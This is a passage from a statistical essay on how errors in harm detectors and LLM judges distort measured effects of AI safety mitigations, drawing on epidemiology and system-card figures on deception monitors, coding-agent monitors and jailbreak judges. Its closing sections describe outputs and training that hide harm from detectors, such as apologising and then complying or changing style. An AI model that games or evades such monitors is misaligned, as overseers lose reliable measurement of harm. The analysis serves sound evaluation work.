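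When error rates differ between the groups, false positives can distort the difference, as well as the ratio, more than false negatives do. For medical screening, *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias* attributes most of the bias in both the difference and the odds ratio to false positives, especially to the gap between the two groups' false positive rates.

### The largest relative reduction a detector can report

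If a mitigation removes all harm, the measured rate falls only to f. The largest relative reduction that the detector can report, on average, is therefore

1 − f / m0

For the detector in the running example, this is 1 − 0.05 / 0.20, or 75%. The same number determines how much smaller mitigations shrink:

measured relative reduction = true relative reduction × (1 − f / m0)

This gives 80% × 0.75 = 60%. The factor is equal to J here only because the measured baseline rate happens to be correct.

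The limit is much lower when harm is rare. In the earlier example with a harm rate of 0.1%, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector flags 1,899 of every million outputs. After a mitigation that removes all harm, the detector still flags 1,000, so the mitigation appears to remove about 47% of the harm.

The next table gives the measured relative reduction for a perfect mitigation with other baseline and false-positive rates. Sensitivity is 0.90 throughout.

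| True harm rate without the mitigation | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77% | 95% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 46% | 82% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

The limit depends mainly on how the false-positive rate compares with the baseline harm rate. When the two rates are equal, the limit is about 47%. To keep the limit at 90%, the false-positive rate must be about a tenth of the harm rate. If a mitigation removes only some of the harm, the measured reduction is the figure in the table multiplied by the true relative reduction. For example, if the harm rate and the false-positive rate were both 1%, a mitigation that removes 80% of harm would appear to remove about 38%.

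The limit also makes good mitigations hard to tell apart. When the baseline harm rate and the false-positive rate are both 0.1%, a mitigation that removes 90% of harm appears to remove 43%, and one that removes 99% appears to remove 47%, even though the first leaves ten times as much harm as the second.

Even a very low false-positive rate can make a mitigation look less effective in real conversations, where unsafe answers are rare. OpenAI's grader flagged 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers as unsafe on self-harm. If one of those 3.7 were a false positive, a mitigation that prevented every unsafe answer would appear to prevent only 73% of them, because the grader would still flag one answer per 100,000.

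This problem is smaller when the measured reduction is large. In one test in *Constitutional Classifiers*, filters lowered the measured attack success rate from about 14% to 0.5%. If the grader's errors were equal in both arms, its false-positive rate could not have been much above 0.5%, and the true relative reduction was between about 96% and 100%, apart from sampling error. The absolute reduction is less certain, because the grader may have missed many successful attacks in both arms.

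### The loss of statistical power

Equal detector errors lower statistical power, which is the chance of finding a statistically significant difference when the mitigation works. They do not increase the risk of finding an effect that doesn't exist, because when the true rates are equal, the measured rates are also equal on average.

The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of outputs needed in each arm:

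n = k·[m0·(1 − m0) + m1·(1 − m1)] / (m0 − m1)²

The constant k depends on the significance level and the power, and is about 7.85 for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The formula gives 61 outputs per arm with the true rates of 20% and 4%, and 128 with the measured rates of 20% and 8%, or about 2.1 times as many. The smaller difference accounts for most of the increase, a factor of (16 / 12)², or 1.78. The rest comes from greater random variation in the mitigated arm, where the measured rate is 8% and the true rate is 4%.

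False alarms increase the required sample size more than missed harm does here, even though they shrink the absolute reduction less. An evaluation would need 80 outputs per arm if the detector had a sensitivity of 0.80 and no false alarms. It would need 90 if the detector caught all harm but had a specificity of 0.95, because false alarms add random variation to both arms.

When harm is rare, detector errors sharply increase the number of outputs needed to detect an effect. Suppose a mitigation lowers the true harm rate from 0.1% to 0.02%. Detecting this reduction would take about 14,700 outputs per arm with a perfect detector. With a sensitivity of 0.90, it would take about 46,600 at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and about 323,000 at a rate of 1%.

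J alone therefore doesn't determine which detector is best at finding an effect. In another example from Collot and colleagues, one judge has a sensitivity of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.975, and the other has a sensitivity of 0.20 and perfect specificity. They prefer the first because its J is 0.225 rather than 0.20. But in the running example, detecting the effect would take about 590 outputs per arm with the first judge and only about 360 with the second.

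Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulations of choosing among three judges. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy ranked models best in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for the judge with the highest ordinary accuracy. However, the simulated judges could have any error rates between 0 and 1, and the simulated violation rates ranged from 1% to 50%. Balanced accuracy seems a reasonable default under those conditions, but a less reasonable one for comparing good detectors on rare harm.

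Evaluators usually send the same requests to both arms and can gain power by comparing the two outputs for each request. Detector errors reduce that gain. Li shows that, for a judge with equal errors, a paired test on N tasks has the same power as a test on N·ρ² tasks with correct labels, where ρ is the correlation between the measured and true differences on each task. Suppose that in the running example every request that produces harm with the mitigation also produces harm without it, and that the detector's errors on the two outputs are independent. The test would then need 42 requests with a perfect detector and 108 with the actual one, or 2.6 times as many.

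Evaluators can often collect a few hundred more automated labels, which would restore the statistical power, but the measured reduction would still be about 12 points. Dividing the measured difference by J corrects its size on average, but it also divides the standard error by J, so the evidence that the mitigation works is no stronger. IARC makes the same point about a similar correction for mismeasured exposures, where an interval that included no effect before the correction still includes it afterwards. Gullen and colleagues were therefore mistaken to suggest that researchers who knew the error rates could avoid the need for a larger sample by calculating the true rates.

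## Which comparisons stay correct when the detector errs?

Some comparisons are correct on average even when the detector makes mistakes. The table lists them with the conditions they need. All of them are still subject to sampling error.

| Comparison | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Finding no effect when there is none | Equal errors |
| Direction of the effect | Equal errors, J above zero |
| Risk ratio | Equal sensitivity, no false positives |
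| Ratio of harmless-output rates | Equal specificity, no missed harm |
| Ratio of two mitigations' absolute reductions | Equal errors in all three arms, J above zero |
| Risk ratio corrected with each arm's precision | Equal sensitivity |

### Whether there is an effect, and its direction

If a mitigation has no effect, p is the same in both arms. If the detector's error rates are also the same in both arms, the measured rates, f + J·p, are equal. In the running example, both would be 20%.

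Limoncella, Grilli and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing bias due to measurement error of an outcome with unknown sensitivity*, warn that errors can differ between groups in a particular sample even when the same process produces them. For example, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 could by chance catch 35 of 50 harmful outputs in one arm and 45 of 50 in the other. The usual confidence interval for the difference between two measured rates already allows for this chance variation, but not for a systematic difference in error rates between the arms.

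When J is positive, the measured reduction, J·(p0 − p1), has the same sign as the true one, so the direction of the effect is correct. Likewise, if the detector's error rates are the same for ten models, it will on average rank all ten in the right order.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) relies on this property. OpenAI used the simulation method described earlier to compare how often GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 produced disallowed content. OpenAI says the automatic labels "may be limited in their precision especially for low prevalence behaviors" but still give a useful signal of direction. Two changes were statistically significant. Disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07%, and disallowed mental-health responses fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%.

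If the errors were equal, both directions are right and the true relative changes were at least as large as the measured ones, apart from sampling error. For example, if false positives made up 0.02 percentage points of each rate for sexual content, the true increase was about 67%. Chance is a bigger concern for the direction than detector error, because OpenAI used a 10% significance level and did not correct for testing several categories. At that level, about one unchanged category in ten would appear to change.

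### The risk ratio without false positives

If the detector never flags a harmless output, the measured rate in each arm is Se·p. With equal sensitivity, Se cancels:

m1 / m0 = (Se·p1) / (Se·p0) = p1 / p0

In the running example, a detector that caught only 8% of harmful outputs would measure rates of 1.6% and 0.32%, and their ratio would still be the true 0.20.

De Smedt, Merrall and colleagues (2018), in *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification*, derive the same result for vaccine effectiveness, which is the relative reduction in disease among vaccinated people. They also show that correcting the estimate for equal errors requires the specificity but not the sensitivity. In the notation used here, the correction is

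p1 / p0 = (m1 − f) / (m0 − f)

In the running example, this ratio is (8 − 5) / (20 − 5) = 0.20. Evaluators who want a relative reduction therefore need to know the false-positive rate, but they don't need to know the sensitivity, only that it is the same in both conditions.

De Smedt and colleagues tested this in simulated populations of 50,000 people. The vaccine was 70% effective, 15% of unvaccinated people caught influenza, and 30% of everyone caught a similar illness that a doctor might mistake for it. Lowering the sensitivity from 1 to 0.5 did not change the estimate when everything else was perfect, but lowering the specificity made the vaccine look clearly less effective. By their formula, wrongly counting one in ten of the similar illnesses as influenza would lower the estimate from 70% to 58%.

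### When nearly perfect specificity is not enough

In the mitigated arm, correct flags make up a share Se·p1 of outputs, and false flags make up about f. The measured risk ratio is close to the true one only if f is small compared with Se·p1. A specificity that sounds excellent may therefore be too low, and a more effective mitigation requires a higher specificity because it lowers p1.

In the running example, Se·p1 is 3.2% and f is 5%. To bring the measured risk ratio within 10% of the true one, f would have to fall to about 0.4%. If the mitigation reduced harm from 20% to 0.1% instead of 4%, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% would make the measured risk ratio 0.011, more than double the true ratio of 0.005. To bring that error down to 10%, f would have to be about 0.008%.

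Eusebi, Speybroeck and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, simulated studies of 10,000 people in which 20% of the unvaccinated had Covid-19 and the true odds ratio was 0.1 or 0.2. With perfect specificity and equal sensitivity in both groups, the measured odds ratio was typically 1% to 3% too high, and only because missed cases slightly affect odds ratios. When specificity was one percentage point lower, at 0.99, the measured odds ratio was typically 8% to 38% too high, though both ends of that range come from simulations in which sensitivity also differed slightly between the groups. When the true odds ratio was 0.1, only about 2.4% of vaccinated people had the disease, so a false-positive rate of 1% added roughly two false cases for every five correctly detected ones.

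Eusebi and colleagues then reanalysed a study from Ontario in which 57 of 3,874 vaccinated people with symptoms tested positive. If the test wrongly flagged 1% of uninfected people, about 38 of those 57 results would be false. The uncorrected data gave an effectiveness of about 93%. Assuming a specificity of about 0.99 and a sensitivity of 0.68 raised it to 96–97%, while assuming a specificity of about 0.999 and a sensitivity of 0.96 left it at 93–94%. They conclude that published estimates of Covid-19 vaccine effectiveness should be fairly robust. That is reasonable for effectiveness, but the lower specificity would roughly halve the estimated remaining risk, which is what a developer cares about when deciding whether a filter leaves too much harm.

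Low specificity distorts a mitigation's measured effect less if false positives can occur only among outputs that the mitigation also makes rarer. *Bias in vaccine effectiveness studies of clinically severe outcomes* describes this for Covid-19 hospitalisations, which can include infected people admitted for unrelated reasons. Protection against hospitalisation combines protection against infection with protection against severe illness once infected. If tests detect infection accurately, unrelated admissions distort only the estimate of protection against severe illness, so the overall estimate cannot fall below the vaccine's effectiveness against infection.

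A detector that never flags refusals would have a similar advantage. Suppose the model answers 50% of requests without the mitigation and 10% with it, and that 40% of its answers are harmful in both arms. The true harm rates are again 20% and 4%. If the detector flags 80% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones, it reports 17.5% and 3.5%, so the ratio is correct at 0.20. The false positives don't change the ratio because they fall by the same 80% as the harmful answers. If the mitigation also made the remaining answers safer, the detector would understate that extra benefit but still report a reduction of at least 80%.

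### The ratio of harmless-output rates

Many developers report the share of safe outputs instead of the share of harmful ones. If the detector misses no harm, every output it leaves unflagged is harmless, and it leaves a share Sp of the harmless outputs unflagged. The measured harmless rate, 1 − m, is therefore Sp·(1 − p), and equal specificity cancels:

(1 − m1) / (1 − m0) = (1 − p1) / (1 − p0)

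In the running example, the true harmless rates are 96% and 80%, a ratio of 1.20. A detector with perfect sensitivity and a specificity of 0.95 would report 91.2% and 76%, also a ratio of 1.20. The actual detector, which misses a fifth of the harm, reports 92% and 80%, a ratio of 1.15.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, on difficult mental-health conversations, a grader rated 68.4% of GPT-5.1 Thinking's responses and 91.5% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's as not unsafe. If the grader missed no unsafe responses and had equal specificity for both models, the true share of safe responses rose by a factor of 1.34, as measured. But the measured 73% reduction in unsafe responses, from 31.6% to 8.5%, would still be wrong unless the specificity were 1. With a specificity of 0.95, the true rates would be about 28% and 3.7%, a reduction of 87%.

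The harmless ratio is also not very informative when harm is rare. A mitigation that lowers the harm rate from 0.1% to 0.02% prevents 80% of harm but raises the harmless rate by a factor of only 1.0008. The ratio is more useful in tests with strong attacks, where a large share of outputs is harmful.

### Comparing two mitigations

Suppose a second mitigation starts from the same baseline and leaves a true harm rate of p2. The measured reduction for each mitigation is J times its true reduction, so J cancels when we divide one by the other:

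(m0 − m1) / (m0 − m2) = (p0 − p1) / (p0 − p2)

If the second mitigation in the running example lowers harm from 20% to 12%, the detector reports 14%. The measured reductions are 12 points for the first mitigation and 6 for the second, while the true ones are 16 and 8. The first reduction is twice the second in both the measured and the true figures. Dividing each reduction by the baseline rate leaves this ratio unchanged, so the ratio of the relative reductions is also correct.

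We can use this to compare the layers of a defence without knowing the detector's error rates. In Anthropic's test of Constitutional Classifiers, described earlier, filtering requests lowered the measured attack success rate from about 14% to 2%, and filtering both requests and answers lowered it to 0.5%. If the grader's errors were equal in all three configurations, filtering requests alone achieved 12 / 13.5, or about 89%, of the true reduction from filtering both.

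Detector errors do distort the ratio between the amounts of harm that two mitigations leave. In the running example, the second mitigation leaves three times as much harm as the first, but the detector reports only 14 / 8, or 1.75 times as much. In Anthropic's test, the filter on requests alone left four times as many measured successes as both filters together. If the grader had a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the true ratio would be about 16.

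J must also be the same for the harm that each mitigation prevents. If one mitigation mainly prevents subtle harm and the other mainly prevents obvious harm, the detector will probably make the second look too effective relative to the first. The ratio is also too uncertain to be useful if the smaller reduction could plausibly be zero.

### Checking only the flagged outputs

Evaluators can also correct a risk ratio by having people check the outputs that the detector flags. As shown earlier, the measured rate times precision equals Se·p. Dividing this product in one arm by the product in the other and solving for the true risk ratio gives

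p1 / p0 = (m1 / m0) × (precision1 / precision0) × (Se0 / Se1)

Limoncella and colleagues attribute this formula to Brenner and Gefeller. If sensitivity is equal in both groups, the last factor is 1. In the running example, precision is 80% without the mitigation and 40% with it, so the corrected risk ratio is 0.40 × 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.20.

This saves reviewers from reading unflagged outputs to find missed harm. In the mitigated arm, they would have to read 9,200 unflagged outputs to find the 80 harmful ones. Checking a random sample of 100 flags from each arm would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.15 to 0.26 for the risk ratio. With 500 from each arm, the interval would be about 0.17 to 0.23.

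The same checks give a minimum for the absolute reduction. In the running example, 16% of all outputs are both flagged and harmful without the mitigation, compared with 3.2% with it. The difference of 12.8 percentage points equals the true reduction multiplied by the sensitivity, which is at most 1, so the true reduction must be at least 12.8 points.

The correction also works when the false-positive rates differ. If the detector wrongly flagged 10% of harmless outputs in the mitigated arm instead of 5%, that arm's measured rate would be 12.8% and its precision would be 25%. The measured risk ratio would be 0.64, but the corrected one would be 0.64 × 0.25 / 0.80 = 0.20. OpenAI could use this method on a result in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which shows more fabricated facts from GPT-5.5 than from GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI suspects that its process for removing personal details from conversations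 causes false positives, and that these may affect the two models differently. Reviewers would need to check flags from both models, because checking only the model that appears worse would remove false positives from only that model's count.

### Why one precision figure for both arms corrects nothing

Evaluators have to estimate the detector's precision separately for each arm, because a single figure used for both would cancel out of the formula and leave the risk ratio unchanged.

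The deception monitor from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), mentioned earlier, illustrates this. OpenAI estimated one precision (81%) and one sensitivity (84%) for the monitor on an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations. Applying these figures to both models lowers the measured rate from 4.8% to 4.6% for o3 and from 2.1% to 2.0% for GPT-5 Thinking, but GPT-5 Thinking's rate is still 0.44 times o3's, which is 56% lower.

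If the monitor had the same error rates for both models, GPT-5 Thinking was deceptive less often, and the true reduction was larger than 56% by an amount that depends on where the 81% applies.

| Assumption | Precision for o3 | Precision for GPT-5 Thinking | True relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal errors, 81% holds for o3 | 81% | 55% | 70% |
| Equal errors, 81% holds for GPT-5 Thinking | 91–92% | 81% | 61% |
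| Equal sensitivity, 81% holds for both | 81% | 81% | 56% |

The last row could be true only if the monitor wrongly flagged o3's honest responses more than twice as often as GPT-5 Thinking's.

The 81% precision may not apply to either model's real conversations. If more than about a tenth of the internal dataset was deceptive, the stated precision and sensitivity imply a false-positive rate above 2.1% on that dataset. The rate in real conversations with GPT-5 Thinking cannot have been that high, because the monitor flagged only 2.1% of its responses. OpenAI's figures support the direction of the change and, if the monitor's error rates were the same for both models, a reduction of at least 56%, but not a more exact number.

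The GPT-5.2 update similarly reports that the deception rate in real conversations fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. It doesn't give the detector's precision or sensitivity with these rates. If the detector's error rates were the same for both models, the true reduction was at least the measured 79%, so the missing figures matter less for the claim that deception fell than for the claim that it still occurs in 1.6% of responses.

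### Testing whether sensitivity is equal

The precision correction assumes that the detector is equally sensitive in both arms, and checking only that detector's flags cannot test this assumption. Limoncella and colleagues propose adding a second, much looser detector that catches most of what the main one misses. People check a sample of both detectors' flags in each arm to estimate what share of the harm found by either detector was found by the main one. A statistical test then compares this share between the arms. The test assumes that the two detectors together catch the same share of harm in both arms.

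In simulations by Limoncella and colleagues, people checked between 250 and 750 cases, since validation studies usually cover hundreds. With 500 cases, the test for a difference in sensitivity usually had at least 80% power if one group's sensitivity was 60% of the other's. Limoncella and colleagues call such differences modest, but they can make a corrected risk ratio wrong by 40%. When one group's sensitivity was 80% of the other's, the test often missed the difference even with 750 cases. A test that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that the corrected ratio is accurate to within 20%.

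If the test finds a difference, evaluators can calculate the risk ratio from the number of confirmed harmful outputs that either detector found in each group. The detectors' combined sensitivity must still be the same in both groups.

### Choosing a stricter threshold

Many detectors produce a score, and evaluators choose the threshold above which an output counts as harmful. A higher threshold reduces false positives but increases the number of harmful outputs missed. Martin recommends a cutoff with very high specificity, meaning very few false positives, for medical tests when the aim is to estimate a ratio.

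The table shows what might happen in the running example if evaluators made the threshold stricter. The last column gives the number of outputs needed in each arm to detect the effect with 80% power.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Outputs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 5% | 12 points | 60% | 128 |
| Strict | 0.50 | 0.1% | 8.0 points | 79% | 137 |
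| Very strict | 0.20 | 0.01% | 3.2 points | 80% | 357 |
| True effect | – | – | 16 points | 80% | 61 |

The strict threshold almost removes the error in the relative reduction and loses very little statistical power, but it shrinks the measured absolute reduction to half its true size. The very strict threshold is hardly better for the relative reduction and much worse for everything else.

When harm is rare, a stricter threshold can even increase power. In the earlier example, a mitigation lowers harm from 0.1% to 0.02%. If a stricter threshold cut the detector's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.50 and its false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, the number of outputs needed per arm would fall from about 46,600 to about 39,200.

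A whooping cough vaccine trial is an extreme example of how the definition of an outcome can change the measured effect. Ward, Cherry and colleagues (2005), in *Efficacy of an acellular pertussis vaccine among adolescents and adults*, randomly gave 2,781 people aged 15 to 65 either a whooping cough (pertussis) vaccine or a hepatitis A vaccine. Over the next two and a half years, the participants had 2,672 illnesses with a cough lasting more than five days, and the two groups had them equally often. When the researchers counted only cases that met their main definition of pertussis, which required laboratory confirmation, the vaccine was 92% effective.

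In the control group, only 0.7% to 5.7% of the people who became ill were infected with the pertussis bacterium, depending on how long they had coughed. Preventing 92% of those infections would have reduced coughs by about 5% at most. With roughly 1,340 coughs in each group, only a difference of more than 7% would have been statistically significant. Martin points out that if the researchers had looked only at coughs, they would have discarded a useful vaccine.

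The strict definition left very few cases. *Acellular Pertussis Vaccine Proves Effective in Adults, Adolescents*, a press release from the US National Institutes of Health, reports ten confirmed cases, nine of them in the control group. The 95% confidence interval for effectiveness ran from 32% to 99%, so the trial showed that the vaccine worked but gave only a rough estimate of how well.

A strict definition can also miss most of the absolute effect. In a study of the heart drug Entresto, Limoncella and colleagues looked for angioedema, a type of swelling that the drug might cause. Of the 34 patients identified by the specific diagnosis code for angioedema, 12 had it. Broader codes for allergic reactions identified another 451 patients. Reviewers checked 96 of them and found 8 cases, which suggests about 38 cases among the 451. The specific code had found at most about a quarter of all cases.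 If it was equally sensitive in the groups being compared, a risk difference calculated from its confirmed cases would be at most about a quarter of the true difference.

When sensitivity is low, it can also differ by a larger factor between the arms. A detector that catches 95% of harm in one arm can catch at most 1.05 times that share in the other, while one that catches 25% could catch up to four times that share. Limoncella and colleagues make this point about patients on new drugs, whose doctors may be more likely to record a specific diagnosis.

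OpenAI's monitor for coding agents shows how a strict threshold could cause such a difference. It rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and human reviewers mainly look at ratings of 3 and 4. On 21 transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as severity 3, the monitor gave a rating of at least 3 in 97.6% of attempts. On 63 borderline transcripts, it did so in only 69% of attempts, although it gave at least a 2 in 98.2%. If a mitigation left only borderline misbehaviour where there had been clear cases, sensitivity at a threshold of 3 would fall from 97.6% to 69%, and a true risk ratio of 0.20 would appear as 0.14 even without false positives. At a threshold of 2, sensitivity would be nearly equal in both arms, but the monitor would probably raise more false alarms.

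## What happens when the detector errs differently in the two arms?

If the detector's sensitivity or specificity differs between the arms, the measured effect can be wrong in either direction. This difference can make a useful mitigation look useless, or make a useless or harmful one look beneficial.

### The signed error of each arm

An arm's signed error, b, is the amount that false positives add to its measured harm rate minus the amount that missed harm takes away:

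b = f·(1 − p) − (1 − Se)·p

The measured rate is p + b, so the measured reduction is

m0 − m1 = (p0 − p1) + (b0 − b1)

The measured reduction is therefore wrong by b0 − b1. If both measured rates are five points too high, the reduction is still correct. In the running example, b is 0 without the mitigation and +4 points with it, so the measured reduction is 16 − 4 = 12 points. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) uses the same formula and points out that equal error rates do not give equal signed errors when the true rates differ.

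Suppose a mitigation changes only the style of the outputs. Each arm has 10,000 outputs, of which 2,000 are harmful, but the new style lowers the detector's sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.50. The detector flags 1,600 harmful outputs without the mitigation and 1,000 with it. It also flags 400 harmless outputs in each arm. The measured rate therefore falls from 20% to 14%, so the mitigation appears to cut harm by 30% although it prevents none.

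In another case, the mitigation cuts the true harm rate from 20% to 4%, but the detector's specificity falls to 0.85 in the mitigation arm. The detector then flags 320 of the 400 harmful outputs and 1,440 of the 9,600 harmless ones. The measured rate is 17.6%, so an 80% reduction looks like a 12% reduction.

The table adds three more cases. Everything not listed is the same as in the running example.

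| Result | True rates | Detector with the mitigation | Measured rates | True change | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented effect | 20% and 20% | Se 0.50 | 20% and 14% | None | −30% |
| Exaggerated effect | 20% and 16% | Se 0.50 | 20% and 12.2% | −20% | −39% |
| Mostly hidden effect | 20% and 4% | Sp 0.85 | 20% and 17.6% | −80% | −12% |
| Benefit that looks like harm | 20% and 4% | Sp 0.80 | 20% and 22.4% | −80% | +12% |
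| Harm that looks like a benefit | 20% and 25% | Se 0.50 | 20% and 16.3% | +25% | −19% |

We can also separate the part of the measured reduction that equal errors would produce from the part due to unequal errors:

m0 − m1 = J0·(p0 − p1) − (Se1 − Se0)·p1 − (f1 − f0)·(1 − p1)

J0 is Youden's J in the arm without the mitigation. In the case with a specificity of 0.85, the first term is 12 points, as before. Sensitivity is equal in both arms, so the second term is zero. The false-positive rate is 10 points higher with the mitigation, which removes 0.10 × 0.96 = 9.6 points and leaves 2.4.

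When harm is rare, a difference in false-positive rates distorts the absolute reduction much more than a difference in sensitivity does. With 4% of outputs harmful, each extra point of false positives adds 0.96 points to the measured rate, while each lost point of sensitivity lowers it by only 0.04. But a difference in sensitivity can distort the risk ratio however rare the harm is. If there are no false positives, the measured risk ratio is the true one multiplied by Se1 / Se0, so halving sensitivity in the mitigated arm halves the measured ratio.

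Small differences in error rates can reverse the sign of small measured effects. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) derives an equivalent formula for companies deciding whether to release a change to an AI product. In his example, a judge detects good answers with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. A change raises the true share of good answers by 2 points, to 65%, but the judge's sensitivity is 3 points lower for the new version. The measured effect is 0.85 × 2 − 0.03 × 65, or −0.25 points.

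A 3-point difference in sensitivity is hard to detect. People would have to check about 1,800 good answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it, according to the usual formula for comparing two proportions.

### Equal accuracy does not mean equal errors

Evaluators often report a detector's accuracy, the share of outputs it labels correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a judge has an accuracy of 0.80 on each of two systems. Both systems have a true attack success rate of 0.50, but the measured rates are 0.46 for one and 0.60 for the other.

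These numbers imply the following error rates.

| | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Accuracy | Youden's J | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If System B were a model without a mitigation and System A the same model with it, the mitigation would appear to cut successful attacks by 23%. Comparing the two values of J would not reveal the problem either, because accuracy and J each combine missed attacks and false alarms into one number, while the measured rate depends on how far they offset each other. With a true rate of 0.50 and an accuracy of 0.80, the measured rate could be anywhere from 0.30, if every mistake is a missed attack, to 0.70, if every mistake is a false alarm.

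Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real comparison, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, in which changing the judge reversed the order of two models. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. If each judge had a positive J and the same error rates on both models, the two judges would on average put the models in the same order. So at least one judge probably had different error rates on the two models, unless the reversal was due to chance.

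### Why mitigations and attacks cause unequal errors

Hiding the name of the arm from the judge does not guarantee equal errors, because the outputs themselves differ. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes how error rates can differ between arms even if the judge treats any given kind of output identically in both. It cites an earlier analysis of three judges that decided whether AI agents had completed web tasks. The judges recognised between 84% and 88% of the successes among the shortest runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. An agent that takes more steps would therefore look less successful than an equally good agent that takes fewer. Ameur and colleagues did not repeat the analysis and caution that length alone may not be the cause.

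A mitigation can change the mix of harmful outputs in the same way, as in the earlier example of a coding-agent monitor that missed borderline misbehaviour more often than clear cases.

A model can apologise, say that it cannot help with a harmful request, and then help anyway. Phrase matching counts such an output as a refusal. If safety training only added an apology to half of a model's harmful outputs, the harm rate measured by an otherwise perfect phrase matcher would halve.

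Language-model judges can make a similar mistake. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, showed 11 judges pairs of outputs that were identical except that one began with "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." The judges should have rated both as equally safe. Nine clearly favoured the output with the apology, and GPT-4 Turbo chose it almost every time. Command R Plus was nearly unaffected, while the smaller Command R tended to prefer the output without the apology.

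In a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had the judges compare outputs from two different models, and added the apology to all of one model's outputs. This raised that model's win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points with five of the judges. Because the judges compared pairs, these results do not measure their sensitivity when labelling single outputs. Newer judges may do better, but high agreement with human labels would not rule out the problem. If most of the safe outputs in a validation set contain an apology, a judge can agree with the labels just by looking for apologies.

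**Style.** *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 outputs, half of them harmful, in different styles. When the outputs were rewritten as stories, new human labels all matched the original labels, but the judges' error rates changed. The table applies these error rates to a model whose outputs are 20% harmful in both styles.

| Judge | Sensitivity, original and story | False-positive rate, original and story | Measured harm, original and story | Apparent change |
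|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.88 and 0.64 | 22% and 14% | 35% and 24% | −32% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 and 0.30 | 10% and 4% | 18% and 9% | −49% |
| WildGuard | 0.98 and 0.88 | 12% and 6% | 29% and 22% | −23% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.96 and 0.98 | 12% and 18% | 29% and 34% | +18% |

Three of the judges would show a substantial improvement from a change of style that prevented no harm, and the fourth would show a deterioration. Each error rate comes from only 50 outputs, so the figures are uncertain. The increase in Llama Guard's false-positive rate, for instance, amounts to three outputs. But HarmBench's increase from 6 to 18 missed harmful outputs is harder to dismiss as chance.

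**Safe discussion of a dangerous topic.** Some mitigations teach a model to give a safe answer instead of refusing. If asked about a poison, the model might explain the symptoms and tell the reader to call a doctor. These answers share many words with harmful ones, so a detector that reacts to the topic will flag them. Such false alarms could easily produce the specificity of 0.85 in the earlier example, where the mitigation replaced 1,600 harmful outputs with harmless ones. If the detector flagged 65% of those replacements and 5% of the other 8,000 harmless outputs, it would raise 1,440 false alarms, or 15% of all harmless outputs.

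Giving the judge more detailed instructions may not solve this. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they could learn from new information but rarely changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their existing tendencies.

The safe behaviour can also be specific to one model. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that Claude 2.1 had a distinct way of responding safely, which both a rule-based judge and GPT-4 often classified as harmful. This mistake was rare with other models, so a comparison with them would have made Claude 2.1 look less safe than it was.

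Some attacks add strings of nonsense characters to a request, which may lead the model to produce nonsense or made-up instructions. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that judges can count these outputs as successes, which makes such attacks look more effective than attacks written in ordinary language. In one study they cite, the judge flagged responses that contained only a marker for an unknown word or the end of the text, and the researchers had to filter them out.

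Whether invented instructions are false positives depends on the definition of harm. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions would not work. An evaluation that counts only usable instructions as harmful would treat the same answer as harmless.

**Training or selection against the detector.** An attack can use the judge's scores to search for a better prompt. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes one such method, GCG-REINFORCE, and warns that the search may find outputs that the judge wrongly scores as harmful. Attacks that generate many answers and keep the highest-scoring one also accumulate false positives.

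Developers can make the same mistake when they choose a mitigation. Suppose one version of a system prompt lowers harm from 20% to 16% and does not affect the detector, so the measured rate is 17%. Another version leaves harm at 20% but changes the style of the responses, which lowers the detector's sensitivity to 0.50, so the measured rate is 14%. Developers who choose the lower measured rate will pick the prompt that prevents no harm. Training a model to reduce the detector's score also favors changes that hide harm from the detector, over many more steps.

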